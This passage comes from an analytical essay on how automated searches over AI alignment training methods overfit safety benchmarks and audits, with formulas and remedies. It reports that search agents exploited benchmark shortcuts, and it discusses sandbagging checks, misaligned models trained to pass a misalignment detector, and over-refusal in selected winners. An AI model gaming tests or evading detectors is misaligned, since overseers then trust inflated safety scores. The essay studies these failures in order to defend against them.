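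For the second method, Wen and colleagues identify a likely cause. The method relies heavily on the strong model's predictions before any training, and these were much less accurate on programming than on mathematics. It probably worked as intended on chat, but the chat test couldn't reveal that it needed accurate initial predictions, because they were always accurate enough there.

The 0.94 on mathematics is also encouraging because the method was developed on chat and therefore could not have picked up the shortcuts that agents found when they searched directly on mathematics. Those shortcuts also worked on the second test set for that task, so a similar score from a search on mathematics would have been weaker evidence.

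Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences between chat responses. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong and corrects the training data accordingly. Its best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. On the original task, the method had a PGR of 0.78. According to the research post, it was not the agents' most effective method, although Anthropic describes it as such.

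In the production trial, Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct the labels usefully. They suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, because they only asked it to choose between A and B with a single token and didn't let it reason first. The trial used one method and one way of asking, so it doesn't show that a PGR of 0.97 falls to zero at scale, and it is weak evidence of how often such methods transfer.

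### Number of candidates or breadth of the metric

Under the Gaussian formula, sampling noise alone is far too small to explain the gaps in the single-benchmark experiment. On a 200-item test where the untrained model passes 40%, noise of 3.5 percentage points in accuracy equals 5.8 points of headroom. The prompt-injection winner closed 69 points less headroom on the hijacking test than on its own benchmark. To get a gap that large by luck alone, the team would have needed at least 10³⁰ candidates.

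The benchmarks vary in size, so some may be noisier than this. Chen and colleagues required each benchmark to have at least 25 independently scored items. With exactly 25, noise would have a standard deviation of about 10 points in accuracy. Even then, the best of 150 equally good methods would gain only about 27 points in accuracy from luck, or 44 points of headroom.

Systematic errors can easily explain the gap. With selection from 150 candidates in a single step, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 16 points in accuracy, or less if the agents accumulated them over many rounds. The gap is compatible with the Gaussian formula, but the formula couldn't have predicted it, because the only way to learn the size of the errors was to run the other tests.

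The three jailbreak teams scored an average of 151 candidates each, about as many as a typical main run, but their winners showed no average improvement on unseen scores. By contrast, the winner of the main jailbreak run, which the pipeline selected on HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench, beat the untrained model on StrongREJECT. The number of candidates can't account for this difference, so the breadth of the scores used for selection is the more likely explanation.

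The 200-item example with independent systematic errors shows why breadth could have such a large effect. The table compares, in percentage points of accuracy, a smaller search with an average over four benchmarks.

| Search | Target gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark, 150 candidates | 8.4 | 12.5 |
| One benchmark, 10 candidates | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| Four benchmarks with independent errors, 150 candidates | 11.3 | 4.2 |
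| Four benchmarks whose systematic errors have a correlation of 0.6, 150 candidates | 9.8 | 8.1 |

Cutting the search to ten candidates reduces the shortfall but gives up over 40% of the real improvement. Adding benchmarks reduces the shortfall and increases the real improvement, because the pipeline selects less on error and more on quality. The benefit is much smaller if the benchmarks have similar errors, so three parts of one benchmark are unlikely to help as much as three benchmarks from different sources.

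The experimental evidence for breadth is weaker than this calculation might suggest. The single-benchmark jailbreak teams had eight agents while the main run had five, and beating the untrained model on one test is a different measure from an average change over three scores. For prompt injection, the held-out test can't show much benefit from breadth because the winner of the narrow search already did well on InjecAgent. Breadth also doesn't guarantee that gains transfer to an audit. When Chen and colleagues admitted only surprising methods on sycophancy, the winner beat the ordinary winner on the same set of benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit.

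Most of these results also rest on one search each. Chen and colleagues compared versions of their pipeline with different parts removed, and noted that repeated runs of the same version differed more than the versions differed from each other. The April and August studies both came out of Anthropic's Fellows Program and share two authors, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, so they aren't fully independent. Both teams have published their code, so other groups can repeat the searches with different models and judges.

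Neither study measured the effect of n, which would require comparing searches of different lengths on the same benchmarks. Researchers could do this without running a new search, because nine of the ten main runs scored more than 150 candidates (the reward-hacking run stopped at 44). For each of those nine, they could take the methods that were leading after 10, 50 and 150 candidates, retrain each with several seeds, and audit all 27 with Petri. If the audit results stopped improving while the benchmark scores kept rising, the gap between them would show how the shortfall grows with n, up to 150.

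## When the divergence should change a decision

A lab can use the same leaderboard to choose a training method and to certify a model as safe enough to deploy. Choosing a method only requires that higher-scoring candidates be better on average, but certifying a model requires knowing how safe it actually is.

Suppose a benchmark overrates every method by 20 points. The ranking is still correct, so the lab chooses the best method. But if the lab requires a true pass rate of 80% and the best method scores 90%, it will approve a model that passes only 70% of the time.

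Suppose the benchmark scores 149 candidates correctly and overrates one mediocre method by 25 points. The average error across all 150 is less than 0.2 points, yet the lab may well pick the wrong method. So neither a large shortfall nor a tiny average error shows whether the lab chose well.

### What each decision requires

A lab choosing among the top candidates mainly needs to know whether the target still rises with the score in that group. If it levels off, as it may have done in the deception audits, the lab loses little by picking any high scorer and can decide on other grounds. Simplicity is a reasonable tie-breaker. More complex methods tended to score higher in the August study, but Chen and colleagues found that this link weakened or reversed among methods from the same stage of a run.

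If true quality falls among the top scorers, the lab should score fewer candidates. *Whether or Where?* describes a way to set the limit. Researchers split their data in half and use one half to compare the true quality of the top scorers with the average. If the top scorers are worse, the researchers find the number of candidates that works best on that half, then check on the other half whether stopping there helps. The method requires true outcomes for many candidates, which are easy to get for mathematics answers. An alignment team would have to audit dozens of trained models to get them, and even then it would have only a few searches to average over.

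Certifying that a model is safe is more demanding than choosing between candidates. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment must be calibrated as well as show low risk. They distinguish between a lab that knows it has failed to align its next model and one that is wrongly confident it has succeeded. If a lab chooses poorly but the score is accurate, it will know it has failed, whereas an inflated score can leave it wrongly confident. They add that if the new model will do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate whether that research can be judged well enough to assess the model after it.

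### The critical count

Let the margin be the winner's score minus the score the lab requires. The *critical count*, n*, is the number of candidates at which the expected shortfall uses up the whole margin. Setting the Gaussian shortfall equal to the margin gives

(s_E² / s_S) · m(n*) = margin

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the candidates' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. Systematic error, where present, also has a standard deviation of 5 points on each benchmark.

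| Test | n* for a 5-point margin | n* for a 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, sampling noise only | 95 | 1.8 million |
| 800 items, sampling noise only | over 10¹⁷ | practically unlimited |
| 200 items, with systematic error | 4 | 36 |
| 800 items, with systematic error | 6 | 130 |
| Four 200-item benchmarks, systematic errors correlated at 0.6 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Four 200-item benchmarks, independent systematic errors | 700 | 4 billion |

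The critical count varies so much because m(n) grows very slowly. Offsetting a small change in the margin or the measurement error takes a very large change in n.

This sensitivity also makes the critical count an unreliable limit on how many candidates to consider. If the lab has underestimated s_E by 10%, the 1.8 million in the first row falls to about 55,000. Labs usually know their systematic error only roughly, so they usually can't estimate within a factor of ten how many candidates their margin allows.

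The critical count is also too high to use as a limit, because a winner selected from that many candidates typically has only about an even chance of meeting the requirement. In the 200-item example with noise alone, the winner's true value has a standard deviation of 2.9 points even after its score is known. To be 95% confident that the winner meets the requirement, the lab needs a margin 4.7 points larger than the expected shortfall. A 10-point margin is then enough for about 140 candidates rather than 1.8 million, and a 5-point margin is enough only for a single candidate chosen in advance.

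### Failures too rare to see

A lab may require that the most serious failures never occur in testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of conversations. The chance that it gets through 300 independent test conversations without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a lab tests 1,000 such models, about 49 will show no failures. Even with 150, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one will show none.

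The lab can detect this by testing a perfect scorer on 300 new conversations, which a bad model has a 4.9% chance of passing. But it must decide beforehand what to do if the model fails. If it moves on to the next perfect scorer after each failure, the new test becomes another round of selection, with a 91% chance that at least one of the 49 passes.

A longer test solves the problem with a modest amount of extra testing per model. With 985 conversations each, the expected number of perfect scorers among 1,000 bad candidates falls from 49 to 0.05. Meeting the same standard for a million bad candidates takes about 1,670 conversations each. Here too, the failure rate matters much more than the number of candidates. To catch models that fail once in 1,000 conversations, both tests would need to be about ten times as long.

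These figures assume that the test detects every failure. *Calibrating alignment evals*, an essay on measuring alignment, points out that a 97% pass rate means something different if the evaluation's sensitivity is 60% rather than 99%. If the test detects only 60% of dangerous answers, a model with a 1% failure rate has a 16% chance of completing 300 conversations with no failure detected, and about 164 of the 1,000 candidates get perfect scores.

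Current audits are larger than this example but small compared with a model's everyday use. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary, Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. If the sessions were independent and none showed a given failure, the lab could be 95% confident that the failure rate in such sessions was below 0.13%. If the two sessions for each scenario always gave the same result, the limit would be 0.26%. A model that failed on average once in 10,000 sessions would show no failures in 2,300 sessions 79% of the time.

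Chen and colleagues list better estimates of rare risks as future work, so that agents can optimize against failures they rarely observe. Such an estimate would also help with certification, but a pipeline that used it for selection would need a second estimate to check the candidate it selected.

### Keeping a detector for validation

The candidates in the rare-failure example pass by luck, but a model trained against a test may pass because it has learned what the test checks. The 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that developers should therefore keep misalignment detectors out of training and use them only to check finished models.

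In the post's example, each of a lab's training ideas has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. The lab's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones would pass, so a lab that keeps training new models with random ideas until one passes ends up with an aligned model half the time.

If the lab instead penalises the model during training for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, training will probably make that change. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance of alignment stays at about 10%.

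In this example, the 50% doesn't depend on how many models failed first, because stopping at the first model that passes doesn't favour extreme scores the way picking the highest of n scores does. According to the post, researchers normally try to get the validation score as high as possible and use earlier scores to choose their next ideas, but this is still much closer to random resampling than to training on the test. The August pipeline also tried to maximise its score and used earlier scores to choose ideas, so the 50% figure doesn't carry over to it directly.

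Another objection, from a commenter, is that alignment ideas may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and half the ideas work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and none do. A random idea still works 10% of the time. In either case, the lab will eventually find a model that passes, but if alignment is hard, that model is always misaligned. The chance of ending up with an aligned model is now 18%.

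The chance that the first model to pass is aligned now depends heavily on how many models failed before it. If the first model tested passes, the chance is 50%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance is 0.3%, because so many failures suggest that alignment is hard and that the pass was a mistake. A lab that reports only the model that passed leaves out the number of failures, which is the most informative part of its results.

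Detectors may also be much worse than in the post's example. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. The post suggests combining several independent detectors. A model that passed seven detectors of that quality would have a 56% chance of being aligned, but only if the detectors' errors were independent, which the measurements of judges suggest is hard to achieve.

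Others see a role for detectors in training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment. It argues that some are better used in training and others better left out, and that those left out determine how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that researchers could iterate, or even train, against detectors to study how to remove misalignment, and that more robust detectors would make this more useful.

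These positions are compatible if a lab has several detectors with different weaknesses, because it can let agents optimize against some of them and keep the others for the final check. To test whether the weaknesses differ, researchers could train a model against one detector and measure how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

### What each remedy removes

Most of the available remedies deal with luck, and only a few address systematic error.

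| Remedy | What it removes or exposes | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh evaluation of the winner | Luck in the reported score | One evaluation on unused items | Systematic error and any mistake in the choice |
| Larger tests | Much of the sampling noise in every score | More testing for every candidate | Systematic error |
| Shrinkage | The expected effect of luck | Rescoring some candidates | Systematic error and uncertainty about the winner |
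| Limited score access | Tuning to particular test items | Possibly slower search | Luck in the winning score and systematic error |
| Several metrics | Errors that the metrics don't share | Another evaluation of every candidate per metric | Errors that the metrics share |
| Reserved audit | Errors specific to the scored tests | The audit, and not using it during the search | Errors that the audit shares |
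| Different judge | Preferences peculiar to the first judge | Regrading saved answers | Preferences that the judges share and flaws in the rubric |

A fresh evaluation of the winner corrects its score for luck with the fewest additional answers. Testing it on 800 new items takes 800 answers and gives a score with a standard error of about 1.8 points. Adding 600 items to the test for all 150 candidates would take 90,000 more answers. However, the larger test also leads to a better choice. In the example with noise alone, it raises the expected real improvement from 10.9 points to 12.5, whereas the fresh evaluation leaves it unchanged.

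Limiting access to scores seems to have little downside, judging by the experiments by Bertran and colleagues. Capping submissions has a larger downside because it also gives up some real improvement.

A reserved audit loses some of its value each time a lab acts on the result. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing. If the lab submits the next winner whenever one fails, for up to five attempts, the chance that an unsafe model gets through rises to 23%. To keep that chance at 5%, each attempt would need a false-pass rate of about 1%. The lab should fix the number of attempts in advance or keep a separate audit for each one.

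Changing the judge is worthwhile only if the new judge makes different mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review of Anthropic's safety report on that model, notes that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The review concludes that some verdicts are stated more confidently than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe. The studies of judges' errors found that a judge from another company may be no more independent.

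For a pipeline like the one in the August study, more varied metrics and a reserved audit with a different judge are probably the best remedies. The study's single-benchmark experiments produced gaps that luck could not explain, and the other remedies would have barely reduced them. A fresh evaluation takes so few resources that it is worth adding anyway.

### What developers publish

Calculating the critical count requires a minimum acceptable score, but developers rarely set one for alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its evaluations of dangerous capabilities by thresholds called High and Critical, which concern what a model can do. Developers usually judge a model's alignment against that of the previous model. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit, with better scores than Sonnet 5,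 Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

Even when a framework names risk levels, the number that would trigger the next level may be unclear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic system card, the blogger Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment remains low. But he calls Anthropic's method for deciding whether a new model has crossed a threshold "a function of vibes" and asks what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold for biological risk.

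Comparing a model's safety score with its predecessor's cancels any error that affects both equally, but not the error that comes from choosing the new model from more candidates. Suppose a lab chose its old model as the best of 5 candidates and its new one as the best of 50, using the 200-item test from the example. The expected shortfall rises from 2.3 points to 4.5, so 2.2 points of the reported improvement are illusory. If automation lets labs compare more candidates for each new model, safety scores will tend to rise a little faster than actual safety.

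Developers do not appear to publish how many candidates they compared before choosing the model they released. The closest they come is listing the versions used in a particular test. For example, Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's description of a check for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained versions, the final version, and one trained only to be helpful. This does not show how many versions Anthropic considered releasing or whether alignment scores influenced the choice.

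The number of candidates scored would not matter if a lab chose the model on other grounds and ran the alignment audit only afterwards. A useful report would therefore state how many candidates were scored on each safety metric, how many failed, and whether the test behind the published score was used at all in selecting the model. Chen and colleagues report most of this for their own searches, so it is feasible.

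The consequences of an inflated score also depend on what else a lab relies on. Besides audits, Anthropic uses reports from pilot use, monitoring of internal use and a review of training data as evidence about alignment. OpenAI's November 2026 post *Managing frontier AI risk* presents alignment as one layer of protection alongside sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful outputs, and monitoring. A 5-point error in one audit matters less if these other sources of evidence and protection would still work when the audit is wrong, and more if a lab loosens its monitoring because the audit score was high.

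### When to stop or retest

Some results should make a team retest the winner before using its score, and others should make it stop the search.

- *The margin is too small.* If the winner's margin is less than the expected shortfall plus an allowance for uncertainty, the team should test it on new items. The same applies to gates, and the 72-billion-parameter winner that passed by 0.001 is an obvious case for a retest.
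- *The score drops more than luck predicts.* In the 200-item example with 150 candidates and no systematic error, the winner should lose about 5 points on a fresh test of the same size. A drop of more than about 14 points would happen only about 2% of the time, so it suggests that the team has underestimated the noise or that the search has tuned its methods to the test items.
- *Scores rise but audits don't.* If successive leaders keep improving on the benchmarks while their audit results stay flat, further search on those benchmarks is probably a waste of money. If the audit results get worse, the team should stop and go back to an earlier leader. It needs a separate audit for certification, because it has now used this one to guide the search.
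- *The best-scoring rejects share a flaw.* If every candidate that outscored the winner failed for the same reason, the winner may have a milder form of the same problem. After the joint runs, for example, the team could have tested the winners on a separate set of everyday requests for signs of over-refusal.
- *The search is about to outgrow its evidence.* Because small searches can miss rare flaws in a metric, the team should audit more of the top scorers before it expands the search.

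A long period without a new best score is weak evidence that the agents have run out of real improvements. In the run on the 72-billion-parameter model, none of the last 112 submissions beat the best score. But if all 227 scored candidates had been independent draws from the same distribution, the best would have appeared at least that early about half the time.

It can still be a good reason to spend the money differently. The 80 hours after the winner appeared took as many as 7,680 GPU-hours, or about $23,000 at the $3 per hour assumed earlier. The agents couldn't have known that nothing better would turn up, but the team could have set aside part of that budget from the start for a second judge and a fresh audit of the winner.
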